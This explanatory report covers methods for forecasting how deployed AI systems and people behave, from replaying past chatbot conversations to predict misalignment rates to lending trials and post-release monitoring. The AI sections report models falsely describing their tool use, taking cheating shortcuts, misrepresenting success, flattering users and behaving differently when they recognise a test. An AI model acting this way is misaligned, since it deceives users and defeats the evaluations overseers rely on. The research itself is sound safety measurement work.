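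The first row shows the method's best result. The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. A forecast based on the old rate would have missed the increase.

The worst example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search for new faults would have found it before that release if OpenAI had been running the simulation then. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The problem was about to triple, but a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought it was nearly solved.

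For 11 of the 20 faults, the simulation's forecast was closer than the assumption that nothing would change, but its average score was slightly worse. That average depends heavily on a few common faults. Without the fifth row of the table, the simulation would have had the better average, and without the first row, its average would have been worse by a much larger margin.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. The large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But sorting the categories this way puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since it is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

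The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts do is also fairly weak. Its advantage was not statistically significant in the forecasts filed in March. It was significant in those filed in April, but the team then found an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the result was just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

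The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 out of 100,000 replies, and a search of its real conversations found none. The prediction assumes that the search finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence that the search can find new faults is that it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that fault was fairly common.

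### An unrealistic simulation or different conversations

A forecast can miss because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. The errors multiply:

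real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay rate) × (replay rate / forecast).

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay gives 12 and the real rate is 36. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6, of which the unrealistic simulation accounts for a factor of 3 and the changed conversations for a factor of 1.2. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the forecast is still 10 but the replay gives 20 and the real rate is 12, the changed conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and the unrealistic simulation makes it too high by a factor of about 1.7. The forecast is then too low by a factor of only 1.2.

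The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software ran the model differently from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software but can't control how conversations change from month to month.

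More recent conversations might reduce the second kind of error. The rate of a fault often changed more from week to week with one model than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the models' standing instructions rather than from users.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Replaying real conversations may also avoid the problem that language models often recognise ordinary safety tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

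Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were with people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

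The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that the model might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

These results come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own old conversations. In a forecast, though, a new model continues conversations where an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice that those replies don't read like its own.

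Other evaluators also find much more test recognition in tests than in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work at Anthropic that translated a model's internal activity into text. The translations showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Chinese models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

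A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being in one in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer tests (72%) but mentioned being in one more often (11%). A developer who only reads what a model writes could conclude that awareness had fallen. In another case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an independent evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would be unreliable.

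It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

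peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

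Awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests for agents and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results and telling it a false purpose made them worse. That fits the experiment on Fable 5.2, where the added line also revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour. If awareness can distort results in either direction, a developer can't correct a test score by subtracting a standard amount, which makes replaying real conversations more attractive.

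### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools as well as writing replies. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The files will have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and a read-only version of network services. If the new agent ran the same command as the old one, it could receive the same result.

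To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one side by side and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against versions of the same judge, so a different judge might do better.

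When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The check on GPT-5.4 is easier, because the records of the original run are most useful when the new agent acts much like the old one.

A simulation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately predict how often a behaviour will occur in use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service agents with simulated customers and tool responses. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. Nubank uses the tests to decide which versions to try with real customers, and still relies on the results of those trials before a full release.

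### Public conversations for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. An outside researcher could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

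*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that rates forecast from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates forecast from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would show a given fault less often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Replaying the conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although no model had shown that fault at the time people wrote the messages.

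Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to work with tools than for the other faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the honesty faults and similar misbehaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

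Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat messages with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Both tests may mainly measure general quality, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

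Newer public data could help forecast how agents behave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. These agents were already in use, but a researcher could replay such sessions with a new model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also uses public conversations, but to measure how well models distinguish 333 transcripts of real use from 413 transcripts of tests.

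### Harms too rare or too new for the sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. If a service handled a billion conversations a week, that failure would happen about 100 times a week.

A developer could sample risky conversations more heavily than others. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is about weapons. The developer could sample these at 100 times the usual rate and count each fault found in them as a hundredth of a fault. This gives a better estimate for the same effort, but it requires knowing which conversations are risky.

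Forecasting a chatbot's behaviour from past conversations requires relevant conversations to exist. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. Evaluators still have to invent situations to test for these risks, and a model may reasonably infer from such an unusual task that it is being tested.

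### Messages written to an older model

Every user message in a replay was written to the old model. The replay shows how the new model answers each message, but not how the person would have replied to that answer.

This method can miss failures that develop over a long conversation. It does test late replies, since a sampled message may be the thirtieth in its conversation, but the new model continues from the old model's replies. If the old model calmly disagreed with a user's delusion throughout, the new model starts from that calm exchange. If the new model had written the earlier replies itself, it might have given in early on, and the user might by now be asking for help with a dangerous plan. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. It would also require simulated users, who were a poor guide to real people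 in the Oxford medical trial.

Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives some idea of how much this matters, because those users had been responding to GPT-5.4. The change in conversations never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product. The real conversations also date from one to three weeks after the release, whereas the growth in requests for personal advice that made GPT-4o's flattery more dangerous in April 2025 took about a year.

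Suppose a new model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations about personal problems, and such conversations make up 2% of the sample of past conversations. The forecast is 20 harmful conversations per 100,000. If people find the new model easier to confide in, and the share of personal conversations rises to 6%, the real figure will be 60, even though the model handles each kind of conversation as predicted. Reweighting the sample would correct the forecast only if the developer knew the new share in advance.

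## Test designs that look for people's responses

To find out before full release how people will respond to a new AI system, a developer has to try it on some of them and watch what they do. Old conversations and loan records can't show how users would answer a new chatbot or how applicants would respond to a new credit score.

### Paying people to game a rule in Kenya

Many Kenyan lenders use a phone app that decides who gets a small loan based partly on how applicants use their phones. A borrower who learns that the app favours people who make many calls can make more calls. In one reported case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a developer can measure such responses in advance and design a rule that accounts for them.

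The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. Its rules predicted traits the researchers already knew for each participant, such as income or intelligence test score.

Participants got a flat payment in some weeks, to show how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them from their phone use as having, for example, a high income.

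The weeks with one paid behaviour gave an estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change. Suppose someone normally sends x₀ texts a week and now earns β cents for each text. The researchers assumed that moving to x texts costs the person ½c(x − x₀)² in effort, so each extra text is more trouble than the last. The person does best by sending

x = x₀ + β/c.

For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so one cent per text would add about 29 texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, and one cent per call would add about two calls. Participants also found it easier to change what they sent than what they received.

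Gaming makes the rule less accurate because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so a high number of texts could reflect either income or skill at gaming. If everyone sent 29 more texts, subtracting 29 from each total would fully correct for the change.

A standard model picks the weights that best fit normal behaviour. With y for the correct payment, it minimises the average of [y − α − βx₀]². The strategy-robust rule minimises the average of

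[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²,

where c varies between people. The added β/c is the gaming that the weight β would itself cause. In the rule for income, this cut the weight on texts sent by about three quarters, but the weight on calls made by only about an eighth.

The table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean square), averaged over all the traits.

| Condition | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
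|---|---|---|
| Stored data on normal phone use | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for when people know the rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| In use, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, rule revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A developer who tested both rules on stored data would have chosen the standard one. But once participants could see the formula and try it out on a calculator in the app, the standard rule's error was 23% higher than when it was secret. When the strategy-robust rule was revealed, its error was 11% higher than when it was secret, but only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's error. An earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported about 8% instead of 9.3%.

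The forecasts correctly predicted which rule would do better and came close to the robust rule's actual performance, but they greatly overstated how badly the standard rule would do. They also rely on cost estimates that the researchers finalised after the experiment. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage could easily be due to chance.

Participants who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, so a short trial of a secret rule might detect almost no effective gaming. Real borrowers, however, have years to work out a rule. To imitate this, the researchers held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with participants when they joined.

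The experiment required months of weekly payments. Asking people is a cheaper way to estimate the costs. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes rules built from survey guesses about how much Kenyans would change their phone use. In simulations, these rules achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement when predicting income and none of it when predicting intelligence.

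A lender could also wait until people game its rule and then retrain it. In one of the researchers' simulations, each retrained rule fitted the latest data well but failed when people responded to it, and the rule kept swinging back and forth without settling.

The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about lending. Because it used rewards that didn't have to be repaid, it can't show how debt affects a borrower or whether a new rule attracts riskier applicants. Phone use also predicted the traits poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

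### Approving a few applicants at random

A lender can learn about the people it normally rejects by approving a small share of applicants regardless of their scores. Monedo's random loans, for example, exposed errors that a test on approved borrowers had missed.

Such loans are expensive. For small US loans, Kozodoi and colleagues used figures of $65 earned on each repaid loan and $155 lost on each default. At those figures, a lender whose random loans go bad 66% of the time, as Monedo's did, loses about $80 per loan. A sample of 1,000 therefore costs about $80,000 and measures the default rate to within about three percentage points. The lender can use the same sample to test several models, until its applicants change.

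A lender can save money by varying the chance of approval. For example, it might approve half of the applicants just below its cut-off and one in 50 of those far below. It would then count each approved applicant from the first group twice and each from the second 50 times, to represent those it rejected. The estimate for the second group will be rough because it depends on a few heavily weighted people. The lender still can't learn how applicants with no chance of approval would have turned out, as with the hiring models that never selected certain kinds of applicant for interview.

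Approving applicants at random shows how today's applicants repay, including any who have learned to raise their score under the current model, but not how they would respond to a new model. If the new model gives a higher score for a low credit card balance and the current one doesn't use the balance, few people in the sample will have paid down a card just to look safer.

### Staged rollout with a group on the old system

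In a staged rollout, a company gives a new system to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and checks the results before each step. It can also keep a randomly chosen group on the old system for months after everyone else has switched.

Keeping a group on the old system helps separate the new system's effects from those of outside events. Suppose a lender's default rate was 10% before launch. A year later, it is 15% under the new model and 12% in the group still on the old one. The economy and other outside changes probably account for two points of the rise, and the new model for three. With 10,000 borrowers on the new model and 1,000 on the old, the three-point estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, mostly because the group on the old model is small.

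Keeping this group on the old system for months also gives slow effects time to appear, such as users coming to rely on a chatbot. But the company has to maintain two systems, and if the new one is better, the group goes without it. The test also has to measure the right outcome. A year-long comparison of thumbs-up ratings would still have favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The comparison fails if the new system affects people on the old one. Borrowers under the new model may discover that paying down a card raises their score and tell friends under the old one. If the old model also counts card balances, defaults will rise in both groups, and the difference between them will understate the harm.

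### Responses that appear only when everyone is affected

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so 10% get one. A company gives an AI writing tool to 100 of them, chosen at random. Nineteen of the 100 get jobs, and the other 900 applicants get the remaining 81. The trial shows a hiring rate of 19% with the tool and 9% without it, a gain of ten percentage points. The company then gives the tool to everyone. There are still 100 jobs, so the hiring rate is 10%, the same as before.

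Write Y₁(s) for the average result among people with the tool when a share s of the market has it, and Y₀(s) for the result among people without it. The trial measures

Y₁(0.1) − Y₀(0.1) = 19% − 9% = 10 points.

The effect of a full release is

Y₁(1) − Y₀(0) = 10% − 10% = 0.

A trial with a hundred times as many applicants would be just as misleading if they still made up a tenth of the market. A short trial also ends before employers adapt. They have little reason to read letters differently when one in ten comes from the tool, but they may stop relying on letters when nearly all do.

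A company can measure such effects by randomizing whole regions or markets instead of individual people. It might give the tool to every applicant in ten cities and to nobody in ten others, then compare how many jobs are filled and how well the new workers do. It could also vary the share of applicants who get the tool from city to city, to find the share at which the benefit disappears.

This design needs many more people, because those in the same city share an economy and tend to have similar results. With m people in each city, and with ρ (rho) for the share of the variation in results that lies between cities, the sample is worth

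total people / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent people. If there are 20 cities with 1,000 people each and ρ is only 0.02, the 20,000 people are worth about 950. Adding people in the same cities hardly helps, while adding cities does.

What happens in one region can also affect another. Someone in a city without the tool may apply for jobs in a city with it, and a video on how to beat a filter can reach every city. If the company retrains a single model on data from all 20 cities, the new system also changes the model in the comparison cities. Even a perfect comparison has to run long enough for the effects to appear. The lending simulations in which a fairness rule widened the gap in credit scores covered many rounds of loans, which would take years with real borrowers.

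### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small p, the answer is close to

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 cases without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is 3 in 10,000, or about one in 3,300. The true rate could still be one in 5,000, and at that rate a trial of 10,000 cases would show no harm about 13.5% of the time. In a service that handles ten million cases, the same rate would mean 2,000 people harmed. A developer would need 15,000 cases without harm to lower the limit to one in 5,000.

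The rule assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the cases are independent. If 500 people supply 20 conversations each, and the harm depends mainly on the person, the trial is closer to 500 cases than to 10,000, and the limit is about one in 170.

Showing that a new system is worse than an old one takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one harm per 5,000 people to two, a company would need roughly 118,000 people in each group.

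### Forecasts with a threshold for withdrawal

Before release, a developer can write down the outcome figures it expects, how and when it will measure them, and what result would make it withdraw the system. This settles, for example, whether a loan counts as bad after 30 days or 90, and makes a bad result harder to explain away. Because OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.4, outsiders could at least see where the forecasts were wrong.

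Suppose a lender expects 3% of new borrowers to fall three months behind on payments within a year, and would consider 5% unacceptable. It decides to withdraw its lending model if the share among 1,000 borrowers exceeds 4%. If the true rate is 3%, the lender will withdraw a sound model about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will withdraw the model about 92% of the time. Raising the threshold to 4.5% nearly eliminates false alarms but lowers the chance of detecting a 5% rate to about 74%.

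Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. A lender that applies the 4% threshold to a new batch of 1,000 borrowers every month has about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating audits of released systems as this kind of statistical problem, in which auditors estimate the risk that a system is breaking a set limit. They note that the outcomes needed for the estimate may arrive late or never.

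The threshold should usually apply to the difference in outcomes between people under the new system and a group still on the old one. Otherwise a recession could force the withdrawal of a good model. In a hospital, the threshold should apply to patients' health rather than the accuracy of a risk score, since a useful score can look inaccurate. No threshold helps with a harm nobody thought to list, and a company can ignore its own threshold unless someone else has the power to enforce it.

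### FRAME and CIRCLE

Few organisations can run such trials for every product they buy. Schwartz and Waters propose a shared testing service called FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation. Sponsors would pay for trials in which large remote panels use commercial AI systems and describe how they rely on, adapt or give up on them. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular figures on usefulness, friction and resilience.

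FRAME would study dangerous uses through substitute tasks that don't expose the panel to harm. For example, a participant might ask a chatbot about a fictional family's debts instead of their own. This removes some of the responses the test is meant to find, since people may take more care, or panic, when the money is theirs. A panel spread across many places also can't show what happens when everyone in one market uses the same system.

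*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a related framework for choosing what to measure, divides an evaluation into six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Its example is a classroom chatbot. Teachers and parents might first say they fear over-reliance. Evaluators define this as teachers and students deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement, then choose observable signs of it, such as teachers checking the chatbot's material less carefully. They run the test, analyse the results, report them to the school, and keep monitoring after release.

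This could catch over-reliance, which a bigger trial would miss because thumbs-up ratings don't measure it. But teachers might also check less because the chatbot's material has improved. To tell the difference, evaluators would need a comparison group or planted errors that a careful teacher should catch. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams may not have the resources to do all this alone.

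### Why incident reports may not measure performance

Reports of accidents and complaints accumulate once a system is in use, but they are not test results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using self-driving cars as an example. California has required companies that test these cars to report their mileage and each disengagement, when the car stops driving itself. A US federal order requires companies to report certain crashes.

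Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10. If A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove two million, A had two crashes per million miles and B had five. But if B drove only in crowded city centres and A mostly on quiet suburban roads, B's cars might still be safer. The companies may also differ in how much they know about their own crashes, and several reports can describe the same crash.

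A low number of disengagements also doesn't necessarily mean safe driving, because a company can reduce them by choosing easier routes. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend a written "evaluation contract". It covers the ability being tested, the outcome used to measure it, the number of opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what is being compared.

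A study of Waymo's cars came closer to this by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. That sample is too small to compare deaths, because human drivers in the United States are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Waymo, which has the best data, was also involved in the study and has an interest in the result.

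Incident reports are still useful for finding faults. A single report of a chatbot encouraging suicide can justify an urgent repair, even though it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to plan and run monitoring after release. They must actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, and if they find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider.

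High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Most of the rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

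The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are delayed. So there is probably no enforceable duty to monitor a lender's scoring model before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

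Article 72 doesn't require a comparison group, so a lender could comply by tracking its default rate and still not know how much of any increase its model had caused. The incident reports will have the same limits as the crash reports unless regulators also learn how many decisions each system made and who they were about.

### Objections to experimenting on people

Random approval gives loans to some people who are likely to default, which would damage their credit scores. A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small and leaving defaults off people's credit records. But borrowers who know that a default won't hurt them may repay less often, which makes the measurement less accurate. The lender could instead forgive the debts afterwards without telling borrowers in advance, but it would then be withholding information they would want.

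Another objection is that a lottery treats similar people differently. This has less force near a cut-off, where a lender already treats people differently when their credit scores are only a point or two apart. Medical researchers justify random assignment by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which option is better. A lender can reasonably claim equipoise when comparing two untested scoring models, but not when lending to people who will almost certainly default. A trial also has to stop if early results show which option is better.

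Consent is harder to obtain outside a laboratory. Participants in the Kenyan study consented, and four ethics committees approved the study. Someone who urgently needs a loan or a job may feel unable to refuse, and a person who opts out of a citywide trial still has to compete with the people in it. Public notice, independent review and a way to get a human decision all help, but none amounts to individual consent.

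Defenders of trials reply that releasing a system to everyone is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis score before outside researchers found how many cases it missed. This is a good reply if the company would otherwise release the system to everyone, but it doesn't justify a trial of a system that nobody has good reason to think is safe.

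The burden on participants also depends on the design. An employer that interviews a few extra applicants at random takes up an afternoon of their time and may give them a job, whereas one that rejects strong applicants at random may deny them a job. Similarly, a hospital that introduces a new risk score on half of its wards takes nothing away from patients on the others. Hiding a score that staff already rely on is riskier, because it could deprive patients of care.
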